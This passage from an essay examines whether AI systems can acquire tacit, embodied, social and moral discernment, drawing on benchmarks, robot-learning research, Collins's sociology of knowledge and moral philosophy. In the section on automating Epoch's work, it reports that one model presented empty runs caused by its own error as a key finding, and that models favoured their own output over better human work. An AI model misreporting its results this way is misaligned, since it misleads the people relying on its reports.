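The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did so for 92.4%, because most of its errors were on the same few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Weaker models repeat mistakes too, but their answers also change from one try to the next.

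People make mistakes too. When four people answered the first question in each family without tools, 90.8% of their answers were correct, even though the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four got right. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row. People and models differ more clearly in the kinds of questions they find hard. Among all the questions the researchers considered, people did best on those about pictures and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while models did the reverse.

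Errors in visual perception accounted for about 73% of the models' wrong answers. Many involved misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects, and objects partly hidden behind others often led to errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of picture families it got completely right rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while the share of mathematical and rule-following families rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Another test from November 2026, *HumanSightBench* (2026), includes only visual questions that people can solve. The best of the eight models tested solved 65.6% of them when allowed three tries.

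Models have been getting better at seeing without ever having moved through a world of solid objects. GPT-6 Astra got 73.9% of the picture families in Humanity's First Exam completely right, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. None of these models controlled a body during the test, and the people who took it looked at the same still pictures. Those people had learned to see by moving around and handling things. That may be the easiest way to learn, but the models' improvement suggests that it is not the only way.

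### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no such improvement can close the gap. They divide human judgment into seven stages (grounding in the world, parsing a situation, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values) and find a basic difference between people and language models at each. They argue that a language model only continues a text, while people perceive a situation, remember similar ones, care about the result and can decide not to judge.

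They describe this as a walk on a graph. Each word is a point, and the links from it carry probabilities learned from data. The model picks one likely word after another without checking whether the resulting sentence is true. More training makes the probabilities more precise, but in their view the model still has only likelihoods, not knowledge.

This is a fair description of how a model produces text, but it leaves out where the probabilities come from. Suppose a model reads the first 40 moves of a chess game and assigns a high probability to a legal and very strong reply. It has only predicted the next word, but to do so reliably in games nobody has played before, it must have some way of keeping track of the pieces. Predicting text therefore sometimes requires a system to represent what the text is about.

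Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give examples that others can check. They write that a model reading a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, because it can't hear the tense voice or see the speaker's face. Current models readily recognise that sentence as a threat. The comparison with people is also unfair, because a person with only the transcript couldn't hear the voice either. This is a case of private information, and a recording would supply much of what is missing.

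Another example is that models split text into pieces before processing it, which could turn "therapist" into "the rapist". This splitting did cause mistakes in spelling and counting letters, but the model then combines the pieces, much as a reader combines letters. Humanity's First Exam includes many tasks that involve reordering text or following exact rules about symbols. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 98.3% of the exam's mathematical and symbolic families.

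The claim that language models lack "any genuine reasoning" is also out of date. As Kelly and colleagues point out, AI has helped to produce computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematical proof does not require an understanding of cause and effect, so the models could still be weak at that. Humanity's First Exam can't settle whether they are, since only two of its 136 families concern causes.

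The claim about uncertainty has held up better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models cannot tell when they don't know something and must always answer. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that large language models could estimate fairly well how likely their answers were to be correct. But models often fail to act on such estimates. Claude models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers to Humanity's First Exam, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Across all the models, only about 4% of wrong responses did not settle on an answer. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so this doubt may not be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

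Better scores can't refute the points about motivation and values in the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say their central worry would remain even if a model were always accurate, because people would still receive finished answers without evaluating them. That worry is a reason to use models carefully, but it doesn't imply that the models will judge badly.

### Solving a cube and turning it

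The models in Humanity's First Exam were strong in mathematics and weaker at seeing, which is a version of an older observation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people do not notice how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard to people partly because they are not very good at it.

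On this view, the skills people find hardest to explain will often be the hardest to program. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox can predict anything, and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but researchers rarely discuss them.

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand illustrates the paradox. An ordinary program worked out how to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Turning the faces with one hand without dropping the cube was the hard part, and a neural network learned to do it through an enormous amount of practice in simulation. The hand succeeded 60% of the time when the solution needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

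### Learning from demonstrations

Robots now often learn by copying people. A person steers the robot's arms through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and how the person moves the arms. A neural network then learns to predict the person's next movement from the images and joint positions. In the simplest method, training reduces the squared difference between the movement the network predicts and the one the person made.

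Training a network to copy demonstrations by minimizing squared error can go badly wrong when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a cup stands in the way, and people steer the robot 30 degrees to the left of it in half the demonstrations and 30 degrees to the right in the other half. If the network always predicts 30 degrees left, its squared error is 0 half the time and 60² = 3,600 the other half, an average of 1,800. If it predicts straight ahead, the squared error is always 30² = 900, so it learns to drive the robot into the cup.

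Newer systems avoid this by learning the whole range of movements that people make. They start with random numbers and adjust them in several steps until the numbers describe one plausible movement, so the robot goes either left or right. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this kind of method in a 2024 system called π0. The company took a model already trained on pictures and text and trained it further on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations with several kinds of robot.

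Small mistakes are another problem. A skilled demonstrator rarely lets the shirt slip, so the robot gets few examples of how to recover when it does. If a task takes 300 small movements and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip the robot can't recover from, the robot will finish only about 74% of the time (0.999 to the power of 300). To do better, it needs to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

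### Learning from trial and error

In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained real robots by combining human demonstrations with practice. The robot tried a task repeatedly, and a person briefly took control when it was going wrong. The tasks included pushing a memory module into a computer's circuit board and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robots reached nearly perfect success rates on most tasks, about twice the average success rate of robots that had only copied people. But they learned each task separately, in a workspace the researchers had prepared for it.

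Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to longer tasks in November 2025, with a system called π\*0.6. To learn from an attempt that lasts several minutes, a robot needs to know which of its movements helped. The company therefore trained a second network to estimate from the camera pictures how much longer the robot would take to finish. Suppose that the estimate is 100 steps, and that after the robot has moved for 10 steps it drops to 80. The robot has saved

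100 − (10 + 80) = 10 steps

compared with what the network expected, so this was a good movement. Training labels each movement as better or worse than expected, and the robot is then told to produce the better kind.

The company reported that this more than doubled the robot's hourly output on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another spent more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a home that was new to it. Robots have been improving quickly, so these results don't show the limits of what such training can achieve.

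This is close to the apprenticeship Cheng had in mind, and nobody writes a rule for how tightly to hold a shirt. The work also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because a coffee machine behaves predictably and a spilled cup gives quick feedback.

### Touch

Many of these robots rely mainly on cameras. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that robots trained mostly on videos of people would not become dexterous, because a video doesn't show what the hands feel. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch. Brooks cited an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a person picked up a match and lit it in a few seconds, but took about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips. The person could still see the match and move every muscle as before.

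Robots can have a sense of touch, though a much cruder one than a human's. In one kind of sensor, a small camera inside the fingertip records how a soft pad changes shape as it presses against things. In 2018, Roberto Calandra and colleagues used such sensors to train a robot on 6,450 attempts to grasp objects. The robot succeeded more often with touch and vision than with vision alone, and it could learn to grip more gently.

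Even very simple touch sensors can help a robot handle objects. In 2023 Zhao-Heng Yin and colleagues covered one side of a robot hand with sensors that detected only whether something was touching them. A neural network trained in simulation then controlled the real hand and could rotate unfamiliar objects without a camera.

A walking robot shows how a machine can learn when to trust touch. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues in Zurich described a four-legged robot that maps the ground ahead with laser scanners or depth cameras and also senses the positions and movements of its own legs. The map can be wrong, because tall grass looks like a solid step and deep snow looks like firm ground. The researchers trained one network in simulation with perfect information about the ground. They then trained a second to walk as well as the first with faulty maps, so it had to learn how much to rely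 on the map and on its legs. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

This closely resembles Polanyi's example of a blind person with a stick, because the network infers what the ground is like from signals about the robot's own joints and body.

### Is this embodied tacit skill?

The robot's ability is tacit in the sense that it shows in what the robot does, and no part of the system contains a statement of how to cross snow. The system can't explain its steps. It also picks out what matters when it gives less weight to a misleading map, without a separate reasoning process. This is a modest form of discernment, limited to walking.

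It is less clear whether the robot's skill is embodied. The skill depends on a body that senses and moves, and the robot registers some of its body's internal state, such as the angles of its joints. But the definition also includes needs, and the robot has none that affect how it learned to judge the ground. Engineers can give machines simple needs, as Keramati and Gutkin's method does with battery charge, but this robot walked in the Alps without them. If needs are essential, its skill is tacit and bodily but not fully embodied. The robot has embodied tacit skill if senses and movement are enough, with a digital computer doing all the processing.

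Someone who thinks discernment requires a body could accept this and reply that the skill belongs to the whole robot, since the program alone can't hike. On this view, the claim was only that no *purely* computational system has embodied discernment. That is true but much weaker than it first appears, because a human brain in a jar couldn't hike either. If adding motors and sensors to a program is enough, then the body supplies something engineers can build, and the skill need not involve anything that can't be computed.

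Critics still have good reasons to think that these machines lack much of what people have. A robot's hand feels far less than a person's, and people usually choose the robot's tasks and decide what counts as success. A robot may need hours of practice on a task that an adult would need to see only once, because the adult has a lifetime of experience handling other things. A robot that copies demonstrations also gets part of its skill from human bodies, because the demonstrator already knew, for example, how hard to pull a sleeve.

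Most of these are differences of degree, and better sensors and more varied practice may reduce them. It is unclear how much a robot's experience would help with judgments that do not involve movement. A robot's hand could detect clammy skin, but a separate sensor could supply the same reading. The body would add something more only if a machine that had learned by acting in the world used the reading better than one that had learned only from records.

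## Is the missing ingredient social and not bodily?

Since 1990 the sociologist Harry Collins has argued that computers fall short of people mainly because they do not belong to a society, and much less because they lack a body. If he is right, a machine with no body might judge human affairs well if people could make it part of their society, and a robot outside that society would misjudge them even with perfect hands.

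### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell one another but don't, which may be because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of a gas laser that physicists were learning to build in the 1970s. Builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor, a heavy part about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser then failed because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long for such fast pulses of current. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. A newcomer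 who spent time with them would copy the frame and might succeed without anyone knowing why it helped. The knowledge stopped being tacit when physicists later wrote the reason down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Collins thinks the only reason people can't balance by following the written rule is that they can't work it out fast enough. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could follow the rule like a set of assembly instructions. The limit is the speed of human brains and muscles, so a faster machine could in principle have the skill, and robots that hike and fold laundry support this.

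*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people maintain it by taking part in that society. Collins's example is cycling in traffic. A cyclist has to know whether a driver's glance means "go ahead", and the answer varies between cities and changes over the years. With the philosopher Martin Kusch, he contrasted saluting with greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but someone who greeted every person in the same way would sometimes seem to be joking, hostile or mad.

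Collins considers collective knowledge the real barrier for machines, because a society keeps changing which greetings are correct, for example, and nobody can give a machine a finished list. People keep up by living in the society. His argument is about how a system could get this knowledge, not whether the knowledge is computable. Collins and the computer scientist Thorne do not rule out that people are themselves "meat machines".

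### Learning to judge by talking

If society matters more than the body, people should be able to learn a field's judgments without doing its work. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans called this ability *interactional expertise* in 2002. A sociologist who spends years talking with plumbers may learn to discuss a tricky installation as a plumber would, without being able to install a boiler.

Collins tested this on himself after spending decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that violent cosmic events send out. In 2006, he and one of these physicists each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

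Nine judges is a small sample, and a talented bluffer might also do well. Another of Collins's experiments helps to rule out bluffing. People with normal colour vision put written questions to someone who could see colours and to a colour-blind person who was pretending to. They could not reliably tell the two apart. But questioners did catch people who pretended to have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Collins thinks the results differed because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about absolute pitch.

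These results fit findings on blind people's knowledge of colour. They also fit ordinary scientific life, in which reviewers and managers of large projects often assess experiments they could not carry out.

Hubert Dreyfus thought Collins had gone too far. They argued over Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and could not use her hands to read Braille, but she spoke fluently and had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world. That is a fair reply about Madeleine, but it gives the body a much smaller role in his theory. If a person needs only feelings and some experience of moving about, then years of handling pipes or lasers can't be essential to judging them.

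### The paper that physicists ignored

Physicists learn from colleagues what not to read. In a 2014 study, Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a paper by a university professor who argued that interferometers, the field's main instruments, could not detect the waves. One of the physicists remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all chose not to study it further.

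The physicists' reasons concerned the paper's source and style more than its equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had few scientific achievements. The journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The style seemed slightly off, and the paper resembled the attacks on relativity that the field had stopped answering. Collins himself added that the physicists' training had already taught them where to look and what to take for granted. In 2015 interferometers of this kind detected gravitational waves, so the physicists had lost nothing.

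Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small groups of people who trust one another. Language models learn from writing, and experts write almost nothing about new ideas until they have talked them over.

Yet several of the physicists' reasons were matters of public record. A program can look up an author's publications and count how often a journal's authors cite each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria, but reply that nobody knows where to set the threshold, and that going by statistics would shut out every radical newcomer. Physicists do make exceptions. Because Joseph Weber had earned their respect, they gave him a hearing when he claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than others believed. But one physicist admitted that their method also risks overlooking "an unknown Einstein".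 Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to a language model, so their example shows how physicists decide, but not whether a model would decide worse.

### Goats after the apocalypse

They did test models on a puzzle. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept. Box A had a 1 in 3 chance of holding the car, and the host could have shown a goat wherever the car was, so box A's chance is still 1 in 3 and box B's is 2 in 3.

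In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen where the prize was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think that people had probably discussed Fraser's puzzle online by then, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. On their account, many apparent gains in intelligence come from changes in what people have written.

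So they made up a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 language models, and all 20 recommended switching to box B. Some of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as something that made no difference.

All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne used considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2 in 3 chance of containing one. One person suggested taking the goat in box C, which was already visible. Two of the ten got the odds wrong, but even they had considered that the goat might be more useful. The models calculated the odds correctly without taking this into account.

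The comparison was not quite fair to the models. The people had just read the ordinary puzzle and its solution, so the apocalypse stood out as the only new thing, whereas the models were given the question without the ordinary puzzle first. Collins and Thorne also left out four of the 14 replies they received. Two disputed the original solution, and two gave no explanation, one of which was just the word "yes". The person who wrote it may have ignored the apocalypse, as the models did. Even so, ten out of 14 against none out of 20 is a large difference.

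Collins and Thorne expect models to match people on this puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because people will have discussed it by then. That result would support their theory only if models kept failing at puzzles nobody has discussed. Their own paper contains a counterexample. Collins once told ChatGPT that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it handled this clue perfectly. They write that how it did this "remains a puzzle."

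A better test would give each generation of models new, unpublished puzzles. Humanity's First Exam, which consists of questions that people find easy, comes close, and the best recent models got nearly all of them right on a single try. Some of those questions may resemble older ones, but public discussion alone seems unlikely to have produced so many right answers.

### A machine in the meeting

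Models can now follow speech, so a laboratory could let one sit in on its meetings. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model picking up the physicists' understanding this way, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that a person completes before joining a specialist group. Collins lacked this too. He could pass for one of the physicists in writing, but by his own account he could not make all the judgments they made.

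They also worry about whose conversations a model would learn from. Scientists control who belongs to an expert group, but a model trained on everybody's conversations would learn from cranks as well as experts. A laboratory could avoid much of this by using only its own meetings and student seminars, though people would have to agree to be recorded and might speak less freely. But these are problems of access and trust. To the extent that the physicists' advantage comes from unrecorded conversations, it is private information that recording would make available to a model.

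Acquiring a group's collective knowledge may require taking part in the group as well as listening to it. Newcomers learn from seeing colleagues wince at things they say, and they also help to change the group's standards. A model that only receives what the group says gets no such correction, and one that stops learning after training will go out of date, as an emigrant's slang does.

There is little evidence yet on how well machines do when they take part. A journalist at the technology newsletter Platformer tried a bot, based on the language model Claude, that stood in for the newsletter's editor. The journalist found about 70% of its comments off the mark, compared with about 5% of the editor's. For example, it objected when the journalist called an angry post a "dunk". It also misread the tone of the staff's group chat. This is one person's impression of one bot, but Collins would predict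 this kind of failure. On the other hand, the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned useful habits from records of other people's conversations, without taking part in any.

### How much of taste fits into words

Taste is the ability to tell which idea, proof or sentence is better, often before being able to explain why. It is tacit but depends very little on the body, so it is a good case for examining whether the missing ingredient is social.

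Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of it people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, among them mathematics, law, journalism and humour, along with 317 million judgments that people had made in the ordinary course of events, such as votes, acceptances and prizes. They then compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

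- **Verifiable:** programs that check definite facts, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests.
- **Articulable:** the same kind of programs plus criteria in plain words, which a language model applies. One criterion for a mathematical answer is that every step follows from the last.
- **Full:** a neural network trained directly on the texts and on what people chose, which also receives the scores from the programs and criteria.

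If the full model predicts better than the criteria do, it has learned something that the criteria leave out. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, and calculated

share put into words = (AUC of the criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For Reddit votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from 0.5, the criteria's share is 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or about 57%.

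| What the models predicted | Share put into words |
|---|---|
| Stories chosen for best-of lists | all of it |
| Votes for jokes | about 85% |
| Prizes for scientific papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of scientific papers | 61% |
| Citations of scientific papers | 58% |
| Votes for stories | 57% |

Across each field as a whole, the criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Programs alone captured far less, as little as 13% in some tasks. In mathematics, correctness checks hardly predicted which answers people would accept on a question-and-answer site.

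Having too few criteria probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For the Reddit stories, the researchers went from eight criteria to 144, and the AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.665 before levelling off. A more serious worry is that the full model may have used clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Correcting for such clues lowered its AUC from 0.79 toward 0.73. At 0.73, the share put into words would be about 72%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on this correction.

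Two readers looked at texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and often found them clear, surprising or new. These qualities were easy to name but hard to describe further, like the "look of the baby" on the nurses' list of signs.

The unstated share tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), as Collins would expect of knowledge that a crowd holds in common. But choices by small panels of editors and judges were the easiest to put into words, which fits less well with his picture of closed groups of experts who judge tacitly.

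Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. They speculate that machines may never master some tasks of this kind, but their method could not detect such a limit. They define the unstated part as what a neural network learned from examples beyond what the written criteria captured, so the method could not distinguish a kind of taste that no machine could learn from noise and personal whim. The study is good evidence that machines can learn preferences nobody has managed to write down, at least given thousands of past choices, but predicting what a crowd will like is not the same as having good taste.

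### Picking out the key finding

After an experiment, a researcher must decide which result matters, usually without a record of thousands of similar choices. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has tested whether models can do this and other parts of its work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two met 65% of Epoch's standards for its employees.

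In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding, and Epoch now partly automates its basic charts.

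A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

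Missing information may explain some of this, since an employee knows from years of conversation what Epoch's readers care about. But a person could wonder why a fifth of the runs came back empty without any inside knowledge of Epoch.

Models also do poorly at coming up with good research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The shortfall could be due to weak ideas or weak execution.

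Mollick (2026) was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers. He saw creativity, judgment and playfulness in the video it produced on the first try, and thought it was at the level of a human expert. Mollick judged one piece by his own taste, whereas Epoch compared many pieces with a fixed standard, though Epoch's tasks also reflect the taste of a single organisation.

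### A counterexample in a haystack

In mathematics, by contrast, AI has recently settled questions that had defeated people for decades. One of them, the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, concerns maps, which turn each point into another point by formulas made only of addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this map, it is

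1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

at every point, so tiny areas keep their size everywhere. A formula of the same kind also undoes the map, by sending (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, such a formula for going back exists.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. A map in three variables consists of three formulas, each with 56 coefficients if terms up to the fifth degree are allowed. Even if every coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 to the power of 168 possible maps, or about 10 to the power of 80. No computer could try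 them all, so the search must have favoured promising candidates, much as chess masters think only of good moves.

This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's view that language models fail when they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. People had written a great deal about the conjecture, but no text contained the counterexample. Collins and Thorne allow for machine discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on the rules that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematicians do agree unusually well on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also write that any field in which computers make real contributions must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to put a field in that category, no success could be evidence against their view.

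Feedback may explain the contrast between mathematics and Epoch's tasks better than society or the body does. A mathematical system can check an attempt, find that it is wrong and try again, which meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. No check can show a researcher which finding is the important one, and colleagues may take months to react. People depend on their community for this kind of correction, which partly supports Collins's view. However, a machine might get it from the community's records, as the full model in the study of preferences did.

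People had also chosen the problem. Mathematicians already thought the Jacobian conjecture mattered, so a correct answer was bound to interest them. A checker also can't decide what matters in a finished proof. In November 2026 physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which describe forces inside the atomic nucleus. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written version. The computer check shows that the proof is correct, but somebody still has to work out which of its ideas are worth reusing.

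## Does moral discernment depend on a living, feeling person?

A machine can use a proof checker to verify its proof, but no similar tool can verify that it was right to break a promise. People disagree about many moral questions, and the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear or never be discovered. Moral judgment therefore often lacks the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skilled intuition needed. Yet most people know someone whose judgment they would trust over a rulebook, and some philosophers have explained such good judgment as a kind of perception.

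### Noticing that a friend needs comfort

Aristotle thought that general statements about how to behave are true only for the most part. He compared ethics to medicine and navigation, where a doctor has to look at the patient and a navigator at the weather. When a law gives the wrong result in an unusual case, he wanted someone to correct it to fit the facts, as the builders of Lesbos used a soft lead ruler that bent to the shape of the stone.

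The philosopher John McDowell developed this idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. In one of his examples, a person misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. Someone else might know the same facts and still go to the party. For McDowell, the difference is that the friend's trouble stands out to the kind person.

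A kind person must be sensitive to other people's feelings, but must also be able to tell when fairness comes first, as when a decision will upset one person but another has a right to it. McDowell concluded that the virtues are a single ability, and that words such as "kind" and "fair" pick out different uses of it.

McDowell also thought that, for a fully virtuous person, the party stops counting as a reason to leave, so they don't weigh it against the friend. He calls this "silencing". Someone who stays but has to fight the wish to go is showing self-control, and hasn't seen the situation quite as the virtuous person does.

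On this account, nobody can separate seeing from caring. McDowell's opponents object that perception only tells us how the world is, and that a person must also have a desire before acting on it. If they are right, a machine could notice that the friend needs comfort without wanting anything. If McDowell is right, a machine that didn't care would never fully share a kind person's view of the situation, though it might still give the same answer when asked what to do.

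Jacobs (2023) likewise thinks that practical wisdom requires trained sensibility and certain habits of desire, but adds that it requires fluency with a range of ethical concepts. Human writing is full of such concepts, including betrayal, tact and cruelty, so a language model has plenty of opportunity to learn how people use them. It is much less clear that a model could acquire the desires from writing.

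### Why a rulebook is not enough

McDowell argued that nobody could write down what a virtuous person knows. However carefully people draw up a moral code, they will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. This need not mean they have changed their minds, since the code never fully captured what they thought.

A defender of codes might reply that anyone who judges consistently must be following some formula, even if nobody has managed to state it. McDowell answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. If *n* is a number's place in the series, the teacher had in mind

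2n

but everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 also fits a formula that gives

2n up to n = 500, and 4n − 1,000 after that

For n = 501, the second formula gives 4 × 501 − 1,000 = 1,004. The first 500 answers can't show which formula the pupil had grasped, and the pupil could misunderstand any further instruction too. McDowell concluded that people follow rules in the same way because they share a sense of which things are similar, which comes from their common nature and way of life. If arithmetic can depend on this shared sense and still have right answers, he saw no reason why ethics could not.

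Moral teaching is similar. An adult tells a child what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and the child goes on to judge new cases. McDowell thought it was no easier to explain how the child could guess a universal formula from so few cases than to explain how the child learns to see which cases are alike.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy went further in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defending particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all. He argued that a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it.

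If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you. But if I find out you stole it from the library, that is no longer a reason to give it back to you, and I should probably take it to the library. Dancy thought all reasons work like this, including reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

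One reply is to state the principle more carefully. "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" covers both the ordinary book and the stolen one. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can itself include the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason, so principles can allow the same fact to favor an act in one case and count against it in another. W. D. Ross had proposed looser principles in 1930. He held that promises and the avoidance of harm always matter, but either can outweigh the other, and people need judgment to decide which does. McDowell's argument is strongest against codes that anyone could apply mechanically, and is weak against principles like Ross's.

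Principles also correct what people think they see. A manager may feel that he can see which applicants are reliable, and may choose men nearly every time. He may be as mistaken as Kahneman was about his officer candidates. The principle that an applicant's sex has no bearing on reliability gives him a reason to distrust his perception. Someone with a distorted moral outlook who relied on perception alone could not discover the mistake, because looking harder would not reveal it.

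### A handbook and a network

In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith posed a dilemma for particularists. People learn which actions are right from a limited number of examples, and then judge new ones. They could not do this if right actions had no pattern in common. But if there is a pattern, it is a moral principle, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

If McDowell is right, no set of written moral rules can specify what kindness requires in every case, and a program that follows such rules will sometimes go badly wrong. A neural network doesn't need written rules because it can learn from examples, and neural networks are good at learning patterns that are too complicated to state. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small networks on descriptions of people killing others or letting them die, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The networks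 could classify new cases without any stated principle. Guarini's cases were very simple, and he doubted that this kind of learning was enough when people have to rethink their earlier judgments.

McDowell's argument is about formulas that express what a person understands, so it does not apply to a trained network, even if the network's fixed set of numbers and calculations counts as a formula. He allowed that a bodily mechanism might explain why people continue a series as expected, which leaves room for a mechanism that gets the answers right. He denied only that people's understanding consists of a mental mechanism that produces the answers.

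A pocket calculator is another example. It continues the series after 1,000 with 1,002, although it shares no way of life with anybody. McDowell could say that 1,002 is correct only because of how people use the instruction "add 2", but that claim would be about what makes an answer correct and would not limit what can produce one.

His appeal to common human nature is a greater difficulty for machines. Like Dreyfus's objection about bodies and needs, it suggests that a network might learn from the same examples as people and then treat new cases differently, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. Researchers can investigate this possibility for moral questions by studying people whose feelings are unusual and by testing the models.

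### Moral judgment after brain damage

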